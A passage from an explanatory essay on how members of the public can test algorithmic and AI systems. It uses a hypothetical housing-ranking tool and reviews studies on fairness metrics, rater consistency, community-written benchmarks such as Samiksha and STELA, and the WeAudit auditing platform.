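One common fairness measure, equal opportunity, compares how many of the people in danger the tool finds in each group:

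people with a crisis whom the tool marked as urgent ÷ all people with a crisis.

This gives 24 ÷ 30 for the long homeless and 8 ÷ 10 for the newly homeless. Both are 80%, so the tool passes.

Another measure, demographic parity, compares how many people in each group the tool marks as urgent, whatever happened to them later:

people whom the tool marked as urgent ÷ all people in the group.

This gives 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, for people who have been homeless for a long time and 12 ÷ 50, or 24%, for people who are newly homeless, so the tool fails badly by this measure.

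Both calculations are correct. Even a perfect tool, which marked exactly the 40 people who had a crisis, would fail demographic parity here, because it would mark 30 people who had long been homeless and 10 who were newly homeless. An engineer could reasonably conclude that demographic parity is the wrong measure when one group really is in more danger.

But the refuge worker's question affects this argument too. Suppose that 10 of the newly homeless people the table lists as having no crisis were seriously hurt, and that the tool marked none of them as urgent. Then 20 newly homeless people were in danger and the tool found 8 of them, so the share it found falls from 80% to 40%. The tool now also fails equal opportunity, a test it had passed based on the same records that made it miss B.

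Testers can choose between these measures without learning their names. The city could ask them whether the two groups should receive similar shares of the flats, or whether people in equal danger should have an equal chance of getting one, regardless of group. An analyst can then turn their answer to this moral question into a formula. The analyst should also explain what the formula leaves out, since a tester who chose equal chances for people in equal danger probably did not mean only danger that the county had recorded.

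The SPARRA workshops show how that last step can go wrong. To test whether patients with little access to resources get inaccurate scores, participants proposed comparing those patients' average score with that of other patients. Suppose the average predicted risk is 20% in both groups, so SPARRA passes the test. If 20% of the better-off patients and 30% of the poorer ones then need emergency admission, SPARRA has underestimated the risk for poorer patients, which is the serious harm the participants wanted to detect. Comparing predicted with actual admissions in each group would reveal it, but the participants needed someone to point out that their own measure would miss it.

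### A card instead of a report

Much of the information testers want already exists in long documents that few of them would finish. Bogucka and colleagues, mostly at Nokia Bell Labs, tried to condense an impact assessment report into a card. The card gives the system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU's AI Act, then its benefits, its risks and the steps taken to address them, and some technical details. The last part lists certifications and ways to report a problem.

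They designed the card with help from three focus groups, which included five AI developers, three compliance experts and four "ordinary individuals". Participants listed what such a card must, should, could and need not contain. They then read a report on an imaginary system that finds crime hotspots in camera footage, and sketched cards for it. The four "ordinary individuals" were not very representative of the general public, since recruitment began with an internal company mailing list, participants' median age was under 28, and everyone worked in industry or academia.

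The second, broader study had 235 online participants, who were again developers, compliance experts and members of the public. The public group was selected to match the US population by age, sex and race. Each person received either the card or a full report and had to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. All three groups preferred the card, and the public liked it most.

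This is good evidence that a short, well-designed document helps people make an argument about a system, and that experts lose nothing by using it. But writing an email is a different task from finding a fault. People can write an excellent email by weighing the benefits and risks on the card. If the organisation never thought of people like B, the card won't mention them, and people writing the email have no reason to notice the omission.

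Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a short description of an AI model easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less. This lower trust could be an advantage for testers, although a company might see it as a defect.

### How a simple explanation can steer testers

Every simplified explanation leaves things out, and the developer usually decides what. Both of the following accounts of the housing tool are true.

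- The tool uses official records to find the people most at risk of a medical crisis or jail. In a check on 100 past applicants, it found 32 of the 40 who went on to have one.
- The tool gives low scores to people who have no hospital, psychiatric or jail records. In a check on 100 past applicants, it missed 8 of the 40 people who went on to have a recorded crisis, and nobody counted the unrecorded ones.

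A tester who reads only the first account may think B's score is a rare mistake, while one who reads only the second may think the tool is useless. The city's supplier would naturally write the first account, perhaps with no intent to mislead, because developers tend to describe what they know best. Bogucka and colleagues cite a study of model cards (the standard information sheets for AI models) that found developers often filled in the training details but neglected evaluations and environmental impact.

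Design, like wording, can steer people. According to research that Bogucka and colleagues review, red makes a risk seem greater, and people have trouble telling whether orange or yellow means more danger. A supplier that prints an accurate figure, such as "misses 8 in 40", in pale green will probably influence some verdicts.

A system that performs well can also make testers less critical of it. *All Eyes on the Ranker* describes three workshops in late 2025 in which 21 people compared two programs that ranked search results from Wikipedia. One matched keywords and the other used a neural model to interpret the query. For the query "famous doctor", the neural program scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality and the keyword program scored 0.09. Participants' trust in the neural program was therefore partly justified, but they also examined it less critically and did not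 notice that the researchers had manipulated some of its results. They repeatedly asked to see the whole process, including how documents were collected, how results were ranked and how a result could be challenged. Most participants were students or other people from a university campus, and a less educated group would not necessarily have done better.

One remedy is to have the system explained by someone with no stake in its approval, such as a person from a university or a tenants' union. In Schmude and colleagues' study, for example, the researcher who answered people's questions had not built either system. The researcher answered only what people asked and, when no information was available, asked why it would have mattered. If the city recorded these unanswered questions, it would have a list of what the supplier had not explained.

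Even an independent explainer may simply repeat the supplier's account if the supplier provides every fact. Schmude and colleagues' explainer relied on public information, but the city would have to give its explainer access to the data and the test results. Some participants also asked what other people, including the researcher, thought of the system. An explainer who answers that question starts to judge the system for the testers, and a tenants' union would have its own view to promote. It is probably safest to share the opinion only after the testers have recorded their verdicts.

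Another remedy is to give testers two contrasting accounts, one written by the supplier and one by a critic, such as the refuge. Each side would check the other's facts. Testers would then see that "32 of 40" and "8 of 40" describe the same result. Reading both accounts takes longer, and some people may assume the truth lies halfway between them even when one is much better supported. An independent explainer could correct that by saying which statements the evidence supports.

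None of these studies compared testers briefed by a developer with testers briefed by someone else, so the case for both remedies rests mainly on reasoning. The city could test them cheaply by dividing 40 testers at random, giving half of them the supplier's account and the other half the refuge's, and having everyone judge the same cases. Each half would then read the other account and judge the cases again. If 15 of the 20 people in one half pass B's ranking at first and only 6 in the other half do, the briefing has had a large effect, and the city should not report the first verdicts as the testers' independent opinion. If the halves still disagree after reading both accounts, the order matters too.

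## Writing test cases that people can judge

A tester may understand how the housing tool works and still be unable to judge a case that looks like this:

| Applicant | Emergency visits | Psychiatric admissions | Jail bookings | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| B | – | – | – | 2 | 260 |

An engineer could run case H-07 from these rows. A resident could hardly say whether the ranking is acceptable, because the rows leave out the violent partner, the car and the child, and don't show who gets a flat. The city could rewrite them as a short scenario:

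> The city has 20 flats to offer this month and 400 applicants. A computer program ranks the applicants using hospital, psychiatric and jail records, and the top 20 get the flats. Applicant A has lived in a shelter for three years. In the past year he went to the emergency room six times and the police took him to jail once. The program ranked him 11th, so he gets a flat. Applicant B left a violent partner three weeks ago and sleeps in a car with her small child. The county has no records about her. The program ranked her 260th, so she does not get a flat. Should the program have ranked B at least as high as A (yes, no or unsure)? Why? If you are unsure, what else would you want to know?

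People can follow this scenario without knowing what a score is, and they can see what each applicant stands to gain or lose. They also have only one decision to make. If they were asked "Is this ranking fair and efficient?", they would have to judge two things at once, and nobody could tell which one a "no" referred to.

If B moved up to 11th place, A would drop to 12th and still get a flat, and the person in 20th place would lose theirs. A simpler version might have A and B compete for the last flat, but that would be false, and testers who think that helping B means removing A from the list are judging a different case.

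The "unsure" option, which DIVE's raters also had, lets people without an opinion say so. The reasons they give show why they chose it. One tester may want to know whether B could stay with her sister, while another may have all the facts and still be torn. The city can add the missing fact for the first tester, but should report the second as undecided.

A case should also be meaningful to the person judging it. Few people will ever choose whom a driverless car hits, as the Moral Machine asked them to, but many residents know somebody who has lost a home or left a violent partner. The city should be able to act on the answer as well. If it cannot change how the tool treats missing records, it would do better to ask what a housing officer should do when an applicant has no records.

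### Thirteen public systems and a fictional social worker

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied how people without technical training reason about similar scenarios. They wrote 13 scenarios based on reported government uses of AI, on subjects from immigration fraud to forest fires. In one, a city housing authority uses an algorithm to prioritise applicants for public housing.

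The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person watched a three-minute video about bias in AI and answered two questions about it, and the researchers removed anyone who got either wrong. The rest then met Eric, a fictional social worker who helps people with housing and employment problems. Eric audits a hiring algorithm as a worked example, with his answers in red beside each question.

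Participants then judged up to three scenarios. For each one, they read how the system worked and saw an example of what it might do. They said what the system might overlook, how risky a mistake would be, what it could lead to, and which groups might suffer. They also chose the group that developers should focus on most.

The paper describes a sample of 130 people but reports results for 110, without explaining the difference. There are 330 risk ratings in total, which would fit 110 people rating three scenarios each. These ratings cover only 12 of the scenarios, leaving out one about personalised coursework.

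The table compares some of the average ratings with severity codes that the researchers had assigned themselves. Both scales run from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Participants' risk rating | Researchers' severity code |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting immigration fraud | 4.34 | 5 |
| Evaluating teaching materials | 4.00 | 1 |
| Finding sex differences in opioid side effects | 4.00 | 5 |
| Planning vaccine distribution | 3.87 | 4 |
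| Allocating housing | 3.86 | 5 |
| Monitoring student performance | 3.22 | 2 |
| Optimising renewable energy | 3.13 | 2 |

Participants clearly distinguished between some scenarios, and Jackson and colleagues conclude that non-experts can tell high-risk systems from low-risk ones. But the participants' ratings agreed only weakly with the severity codes. Ratings rose by only 0.14 for each extra point of severity, or about half a point between the least and most severe scenarios. Participants even rated the system for teaching materials as slightly riskier than the one for housing.

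The researchers' codes are also a debatable standard, since a parent or teacher might know better than the research team how much harm bad teaching materials can do. Or participants may have had to imagine the stakes, because the short description of that system doesn't mention anyone who could lose anything.

About 37% of the variance in the ratings came from stable differences between people, while the scenario explained only about 11%. Jackson and colleagues call this "principled subjectivity", meaning that people apply lasting values but adapt them to the case. The evidence that these differences reflect values is weaker, because none of the five personal values the researchers tested predicted the ratings, and the same pattern would appear if some people simply preferred higher numbers.

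Gender, age, income and minority status did not clearly predict the ratings either. The researchers infer that participatory projects should concentrate on discussion rather than demographic representation. That conclusion is too strong for a study of about 110 people, which could easily miss moderate differences between groups.

### Naming the groups at risk

Jackson and colleagues also checked whether participants named the groups that the research team considered vulnerable. They used two measures:

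precision = expected groups named ÷ all groups named

recall = expected groups named ÷ all groups on the researchers' list

The list for housing contained socioeconomic status, race or ethnicity, disability and parental status. A tester who named race, disability and gender would have a precision of two thirds and a recall of one half. Gender would count as an error, although applicant B gives a good reason to name it.

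In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one expected group, and on average they named about 52% of the expected groups. Recall was at least 86% for race and national origin, but only 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for parental status. The paper gives no overall figure for precision. Participants sometimes named groups, such as veterans, that were on none of the lists.

Everyone who judged the housing scenario named an expected group, compared with 30% for the teaching materials scenario. Much of that gap could be due to chance, because the housing scenario had four expected groups and the teaching materials scenario had only one. A person who picked three groups at random from a list of 12 would include at least one of the four 75% of the time, but the single one only 25% of the time.

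Jackson and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to name veterans and parents as at risk of bias than to choose them as the developers' main concern. The reverse was true of people with low incomes. The researchers suggest that participants struggled to turn their awareness of bias into design choices.

The evidence for this is thin. The largest departure from the counts the researchers would expect if the two questions drew the same answers was 1.52 on a standardised scale, below the usual threshold of about 2. The questions also differed. Participants could name several groups at risk but had to choose one as most important, so a person could sensibly believe that a system might harm veterans and still put poverty first.

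The study therefore shows that people can raise relevant concerns about a public system after a few minutes of preparation. It can't show how many residents could do so, because the quiz removed those who had not understood the video. The researchers acknowledge that Eric may also have steered people towards concerns about social inequality. The participants had no personal stake, and they judged how risky a system would be rather than whether a particular output was wrong.

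Ninety per cent of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but about half agreed that an algorithm should pursue only its main goals and leave aside people's needs and welfare. At least 39% must have agreed with both statements, which raises doubts about the answers.

### When the wording changes the verdict

People who endorse two opposite statements may not have had an opinion until they were asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the human ratings used to train and test AI also reflect opinions people formed only when asked. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several issues. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can also change the results greatly.

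The researchers distinguish settled preferences from constructed ones, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. To look for constructed preferences, they used a dataset in which 100 people had rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests asked for roughly the same thing in different words.

| What both requests asked for | Average rating of each wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
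|---|---|---|
| Pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to the first reactor request and 0 to the second, although both described tampering with the reactor while defeating its safety measures.

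This is the strongest evidence against taking testers' verdicts at face value. It fits the results of Jackson and colleagues better than it might seem to, because none of their participants rated the same scenario twice. A person can be consistently more worried about AI than other people across scenarios and still reverse a particular verdict when the wording changes.

However, this evidence is limited because one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the two about the app are not quite the same. One request specified finding weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asked for "detailed steps". A rater who scored the second higher may have noticed this difference. Three pairs are also too few to show how common such swings are in other kinds of test.

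The averages also changed less than the individual ratings. For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, but these changes cancelled out and the average moved by only about one point. A large panel could therefore have given the same verdict on either wording, while a panel of three might easily have reversed its verdict. Even a large panel's average can shift with the wording, as it did by 15 points for the reactor requests.

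Ghafouri and colleagues also found that some people had rated the same exchange more than once. One gave a chatbot's "Hi there!" scores of 10, 50 and 100. We can learn little about moral judgment from these scores because a greeting gives people nothing moral to judge. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have seen it differently each time. Discussion or a clearer question might help in cases like the second, but probably not in cases like the first.

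### Paired wordings as a check

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into the test. Organisers can repeat a few cases later on and present a few others in a second wording that means the same. They can then calculate how consistent the answers are:

consistency = pairs with matching answers ÷ all pairs

On a 100-point scale, two ratings might count as matching if they are within 15 points of each other. For the housing tool, two answers would match if a tester chose the same option ("yes", "no" or "unsure") both times.

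Suppose 40 testers judge 12 housing cases, and three of the cases return later in different words. This produces 120 pairs of answers. If 30 pairs don't match, consistency is 75%, but the city needs to know where the mismatches are:

- If ten testers account for all 30, those people may be tired, confused or indifferent.
- If 24 of the 30 concern B's case and 20 of those testers moved from "no" to "yes", one wording is probably pushing people towards an answer.
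- If 24 concern B's case and the testers moved in both directions equally, many of them may have no settled view, and the city should report that.

Half of the testers should see one wording first, and the other half should see the other wording first. Otherwise the city might mistake a change of mind during the session for an effect of the wording.

Writing a fair pair is hard because two versions can seem equivalent when they aren't. "She sleeps in a car with her small child" and "She and her small child sleep in a car" are equivalent. But "The county has no records about her" and "She has not needed a hospital in the past year" differ in meaning, because B may have given a hospital a false name to hide from her partner, so a tester who answers these two versions differently has understood the case well.

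Rewording a request doesn't make a test broader. Microsoft's practical guide *Build a prompt set and assertions for an eval* counts three rewordings as one case. It recommends three to five wordings for each scenario and a new scenario whenever the audience, the stakes or the available information changes.

Consistency checks miss differences in how people interpret a question, because each person can still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which might mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. In the housing scenario, one tester may take "should" to mean "according to the city's rules" and another to mean "in a just world". Both would pass every check, so the city has to read their reasons to see the difference.

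Dropping the least consistent testers can change the panel's standard. In the harm dataset, removing the raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues classed as highly inconsistent reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half had given ratings about 13 points lower on average, so removing them made the panel stricter.

That calculation also used a more doubtful measure than paired wordings. It compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. A rater who distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones on the same theme can therefore look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting raters this way leads to better-trained AI systems. For now, the city would do better to use mismatches to fix its test cases than to remove testers.

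### From focus groups to rules

Some judgments may be unstable because people have had no time to think. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), an early Google DeepMind project, gave people that time before turning their views into rules for chatbots. The researchers held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States, with two sessions for each of four communities: women, Latino people, African American people and Southeast Asian people.

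Experts on hateful speech first listed themes that mattered to each community. The researchers then used one chatbot to try to provoke another on those themes, and chose six to ten of the resulting conversations for each session. They looked for borderline cases because a group would have little to discuss if an answer was obviously harmless or obviously vile.

Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and gave their reasons. They then discussed the answers for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated each one again anonymously. The first group from each community could also name missing themes, which the researchers added for the second group.

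In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship. The chatbot first says the user would probably qualify. It takes this back after learning that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years, because the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant wanted the chatbot to say that it couldn't decide this and to direct the user to somebody who could. Another worried that such an answer might discourage people from pursuing higher education.

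Two researchers turned participants' comments into rules. For example, when a participant said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgmental towards the user. They then merged similar rules from different groups, which left 38. Outside experts checked whether the wording was faithful to what participants had said.

The focus groups' rules differed from those that AI developers had published for three models. About 11% of the groups' rules were about avoiding harm, compared with 30% to 73% of the developers'. About 21% called for impartiality, compared with at most 4% of the developers'. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose experiences are often dismissed may care especially about fair and careful answers. That is plausible, but the researchers had also left out the most toxic conversations, so participants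 had less reason to ask for rules against them.

Some information was lost when comments were turned into rules. A rule went into the set if either researcher had identified it, so it might reflect a whole group's view or a single person's remark. Three groups had objected in slightly different terms to chatbots making assumptions about users, and the merged rule does not show who objected or how strongly. The participants never had to agree with each other, and Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not propose the rules themselves.

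Other projects from the same period made different compromises. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes online dialogues with a representative sample of Americans, one of which produced more than 1,000 statements about what a chatbot should achieve or avoid. Nobody could vote on all of them, so software predicted the missing votes. *CALMA* (2025) describes Wikibench, which lets a community choose the test data through discussion and record where its members are uncertain or disagree. This keeps some of what STELA lost, but it requires a community that has time for the work and wants to do it.

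### Questions written by the people who would ask them

Samiksha, an Indian project, let future users write the test questions. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes its first trial, which tested health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers interviewed five civil society organisations about what people ask and what makes a good answer. Karya, a platform that gives digital work to people in rural and poor communities, then paid 15 native speakers to write questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist.

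They wrote 810 questions on eight topics. One was about what to do when older women at home say a baby should be breastfed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. An engineer writing a question about breastfeeding might not have thought to include the older women's advice.

The writers also adapted 780 questions from real chatbot logs, but these questions proved less useful. People had typed them in the middle of longer conversations, so they often made little sense on their own. To turn such a question into a good test case, somebody may have to restore the facts that the user had already given.

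Examples helped the writers but also narrowed their thinking. After seeing a sample question about snake bites, several people wrote about rat bites. After a sample about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit, one person asked about papaya. Hamna and colleagues plan to use more general examples in future. For the housing tool, the city could ask testers for their own cases before showing them H-07. Otherwise, many testers may write similar stories about women in cars.

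Three language models then answered about half of the questions, and 23 people, more than half of whom had also written questions, judged the answers. They rated whether each answer was clear, helpful, accurate, and complete but concise, choosing "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for each of these four criteria. They also compared pairs of answers, with "not sure" as an option. In both tasks they recorded their reasons as voice notes, a method that would also suit housing applicants who find writing difficult.

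The four criteria came from the interviews, but much of what the organisations said did not fit them. For example, the organisations wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before giving advice. One said that if a woman's family opposes her training for a job, a chatbot should not just tell her to ignore them. A judge could rate such an answer as unhelpful, but somebody would have to listen to the voice note to find out why.

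The organisations also disagreed. One saw value in a reassuring answer even if it was slightly misleading, while another wanted complete and accurate answers with references. The final form has a criterion for accuracy but none for reassurance, so it favours the second organisation's view. That may be the right choice for medical advice, but the form's designers made it before any judge saw an answer.

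The researchers also had two language models judge the answers. The models' scores correlated at only 0.13 with the people's, and at 0.40 with each other's. The models gave nearly everything high marks, whereas people objected more to missing information, factual errors and awkward language. The people may have been wrong, especially about medical accuracy, which they judged from general knowledge. One of the models was GPT-4o, from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, a community that writes its own questions but leaves the judging to a model could get verdicts that its members don't share.

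### Turning a concern into a score

Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, with over 100,000 human evaluations, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. The organisation, which wants the public to have more say over AI, helped design Samiksha. It says experts checked a sample of the community's verdicts and agreed with them, but it gives no figures.

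Its main example resembles applicant B's situation. A woman tells a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want to send him to jail and asks what she can do to stay safe. The chatbot replies in English, cites a law on domestic violence and tells her how to apply to an official or a magistrate.

The Collective Intelligence Project calls this answer technically correct and expects it to pass most tests. It might even do fairly well on Samiksha's own criteria, since it is clear, concise and apparently accurate, and would probably lose marks only for helpfulness. A better answer, based on a helpline counsellor's experience, offers the woman a confidential number she can call at any hour. Another explains that a court can order her husband not to hurt her, without jailing him.

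To detect the difference reliably, a test needs narrower criteria. Microsoft's guide recommends checks that people can verify directly in the output and that a second reviewer would apply in the same way. "Culturally sensitive" fails that standard. The woman's case could become scorable like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| A counsellor's objection | The chatbot ignored what she said about jail |
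| Rule | Respect the limits that a user sets |
| Test case | Her message, in her own mixture of languages |
| Check 1 | The reply uses the same mixture of languages |
| Check 2 | It gives her a way to get help today |
| Check 3 | It offers an option that does not send her husband to jail |

Different people could now score hundreds of replies and mostly agree. But a cold reply that lists a telephone number and a type of court order would pass all three checks. The checks also leave out the counsellor's sense of when to ask a question before giving advice. Adding them up loses more information, because a reply that meets any two scores 67%, whether it used the wrong language or ignored the woman's main condition. Making check 3 compulsory would fix that, but somebody has to decide that it matters most.

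The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Weval, a free platform on which people can build tests of this sort. The organisation's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* describes a hypothetical doctor in Mumbai whose chatbot blames a well-nourished patient's joint pain and hair loss on malnutrition and poor sanitation. She could describe such patients and what a good diagnosis should consider, and Weval would test the most popular language models on those cases. A policymaker or a psychiatrist could do the same with their own criteria.

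The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* explains that each test on the platform has a blueprint with scoring criteria, question templates and a validation procedure. Existing blueprints cover subjects such as mental health and regional law. The organisation warns that a question's phrasing can change a model's results considerably, so paired wordings help to check the system as well as the testers.

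Weval makes it much easier for a refuge or a clinic to write a test without hiring engineers, but the finished test may not capture what its author meant. The organisation says it has solved the problem of turning expertise into evaluations, but the doctor in its example is imaginary. A test written by one expert also reflects that person's opinions, and the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Weval combines many tests into overall rankings, so a model's failure on one refuge's cases could easily go unnoticed.

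Organisers can check the translation by showing the finished case to the people who raised the concern. In STELA, outside experts reviewed the rules, but the participants did not. For the city's chatbot, the refuge worker could read ten replies and say which she would accept before seeing how the checks had scored them. If she rejects a reply that passed, the organisers can ask her why and try to add a check. If she can't give a reason that a second reviewer could apply, a person should keep judging that case.

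## Whether the findings are useful and lead to changes

Suppose the city invites 15 housing applicants to test the tool. They spend a day on it and report that people without county records end up at the bottom of the list. The city does not change the ranking, but announces that applicants have tested the tool. Applicant B is worse off than if nobody had held a test, because when she complains, an official can reply that the city has already consulted people like her. The supplier has also obtained 15 days of work finding faults very cheaply.

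Some critics think participation counts only if it carries power. The strongest form of this view is that, however well the organisers choose the testers and explain the system, a test that gives testers no power over the result serves the developer and can make the system look more legitimate than it is. Critics call this participation-washing. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports interviews with 18 people who run participatory projects in machine learning. They acknowledged that organisations have pragmatic reasons for such projects, including better performance and a more legitimate launch. Most also had strong personal reasons, such as wanting other people to decide what a model is for. Organisers can therefore be sincere even if their employer mainly wants the appearance of consent.

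Testers without power can still bring about changes, because a developer who wants a system to work well may fix a fault no matter who reports it. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### From consulting to owning

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on nine traditions, including participatory design and theories of deliberation, to build a four-level scale of participation.

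| Level | What people do | In a test of the housing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Express preferences | Applicants rate 12 rankings that the city has picked |
| Include | Discuss options that others have defined | Applicants debate three ways to treat missing records |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Applicants and city staff write cases and possible fixes together, and the city chooses |
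| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | Applicants decide what to test and whether the city may keep using the tool |

Stakeholders can have a higher level of involvement in some parts of a project than in others. For example, applicants may control the testing by writing every test case but have no say over what happens to the tool afterwards.

Delgado and colleagues then applied the scale to 80 research papers on participatory AI design. Most of the projects only consulted people. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, for example the data it used or the threshold for a decision. Eight projects aimed to let participants shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Sixty-eight projects collected people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys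 and interviews, and 57 of these did so only once.

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. The sample partly explains this, since a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have become a paper about designing an AI system. Sometimes the organisers have no choice either. For *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed people in the public sector who said that legislation had required the use of AI risk assessment tools, which left only how to use them open to discussion.

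The 2023 paper does not argue that every project should hand over ownership. One researcher interviewed for it admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this was better than nothing. It is if the two hours improve the system, but not if they improve nothing and the organisation later cites the session as approval.

### Five things to measure

To find out whether a participatory test was worth holding, the city would need to measure five things.

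| Measure | How the city could check it | Do studies usually measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| New harms | Give experts the same number of hours and compare the two lists of faults | Rarely |
| Correctness | Rerun each reported case, and ask people who know the subject about the objection | Often, by very different standards |
| Repeatability | Recruit a second panel in the same way and see what it finds | Rarely |
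| Cost | Add up pay, staff time, partners' time and the hours spent reading reports | Pay often, the rest seldom |
| Changes | Test the system again after a year | Rarely |

Lam and colleagues came close to the first measure, and the organisers of the Penn State contest reran entries to check correctness. After consulting the public, OpenAI reported changes to its written rules rather than to a product.

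Suppose 15 applicants and frontline workers send the city 60 reports about the housing tool. An analyst and a refuge worker confirm 45 of them, or 75%. Many describe the same problem, so the 45 reports cover 18 different faults. Experts given the same number of hours found seven of these, so the other 11 are new. If the exercise cost $9,000, finding each new fault cost about $820. A year later, the city has fixed four of the 11.

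A second panel would show how much depends on who came, and would also help the city estimate how many faults nobody has found. If the second panel finds 16 faults, and nine of them are among the first panel's 18, it has found half of what the first panel found. If it has also found half of all the faults that exist, the total is

18 × 16 ÷ 9 = 32.

Together, the two panels found 25 different faults, so the formula gives about seven still undiscovered. That estimate is probably too low, because the formula assumes every fault is equally easy to find, and both panels may lack anyone who could recognise the hardest ones.

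A count also gives every fault equal weight. The city could fix four confusing labels, leave case H-07 unresolved and still report that it had fixed four of 11, so it should publish the list as well as the number.

### WeAudit

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make ordinary users' findings more useful to developers. They first watched 11 members of the public test an image generator and interviewed seven industry practitioners. The users often sensed that an image was wrong but struggled to say why. The practitioners wanted to know what users had seen, why they thought it was harmful, and to whom.

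The resulting website guides testers through six activities.

1. **Explore.** Type requests that might produce harmful images.
2. **Inspect.** Look at the images, if possible beside those from a second request.
3. **Reflect.** Consider whom the images could harm, drawing on personal experience.
4. **Report.** Describe what is in the images, why it is harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if someone fixed the problem.
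5. **Discuss.** Comment on other people's reports in a forum.
6. **Verify.** Say whether a report is clear and whether its objection makes sense.

Deng and colleagues arrange these activities in two loops, one for investigating and one for deliberating. Reflecting and reporting belong to both, because a report gives other people something to discuss, and their discussion may lead a tester to try new requests. Testers are asked about a fix mainly because their answers often reveal what they objected to. They can also tick a box if a problem concerns their own identity or people they know.

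Forty-five students at a US university used the site to test Stable Diffusion, an image generator. After a ten-minute introduction, they worked alone for 40 minutes, then completed a survey and discussed the experience as a group. They could use the forum for the next three weeks. The students submitted 164 reports, and 17 students wrote 62 comments on 43 of the reports.

Comparing images seems to have helped the students find problems. About three quarters of the reports compared the results of different requests. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. However, every group had the comparison page, so the study cannot show how many problems the students would have missed without it.

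The study by Deng and colleagues has large gaps on the five measures. They conclude that the students found previously undetected biases, but no experts tested the same system for comparison. Race and gender made up 69% of the students' tags for affected groups, and experts have studied both for years. The site also offered examples from earlier expert audits. Students who looked at more examples submitted more reports for each request they tried, but some of these reports were close variations on the examples. After seeing a comparison of professional and unprofessional hairstyles, one student reported on professional and unprofessional headshots.

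The site showed testers which topics others had neglected. Twelve students said this encouraged them to explore other topics, and one chose disability for that reason. Race and gender still dominated, so an on-screen hint is probably a weak substitute for recruiting people with different experiences.

To check the reports, the researchers hired 84 crowdworkers. On average, 80% of them said they could understand why the student found the images harmful. This check was easy to pass, since a person can understand an objection and still disagree with it. Nobody reran the requests to see if the problem came back. In a few cases, the whole research team understood a report but most of the crowdworkers did not. The researchers suspect that these students belonged to groups with few members among the crowdworkers. A company that discarded every report that failed this check might lose the ones it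 most needed.

The study recorded no change to the image generator, but four months later, 15 of the 17 student testers who answered a follow-up survey said the session had changed their awareness of AI's biases and harms. This is a benefit, but people harmed by a system usually want a test to lead to changes in the system itself.

### What practitioners could and could not use

Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI at work read the students' reports and comments. They liked the explanations of who might suffer and why. One thought the tick box about identity would help a team give reports more weight without collecting detailed personal data. Several valued the forum because it showed the reasons behind disagreements, which a vote would hide.

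There were also practical problems. Nobody knew how to read thousands of written explanations efficiently. Dozens of the 164 reports were hard to interpret, perhaps because the site never asked students to imagine a specific use for the images. Some practitioners wanted a rating of how severe each harm was. Deciding how to pay participants was also difficult, since students tried about five sets of requests for every report. Paying per report would leave most of that work unpaid, but paying for time might reward people who only pretended to explore.

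None of the ten practitioners had to act on a report about their own product, and they could call a report useful in an interview without committing to anything. Three of them had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the site's design.

Several practitioners liked the forum partly because they could give priority to reports that surprised other users. One explained that surprise shows how people would react if somebody posted the images on Twitter. This should worry supporters of first-hand testing, because a harm that an affected community has known about for years may not surprise anyone in it, and practitioners would then give it low priority.

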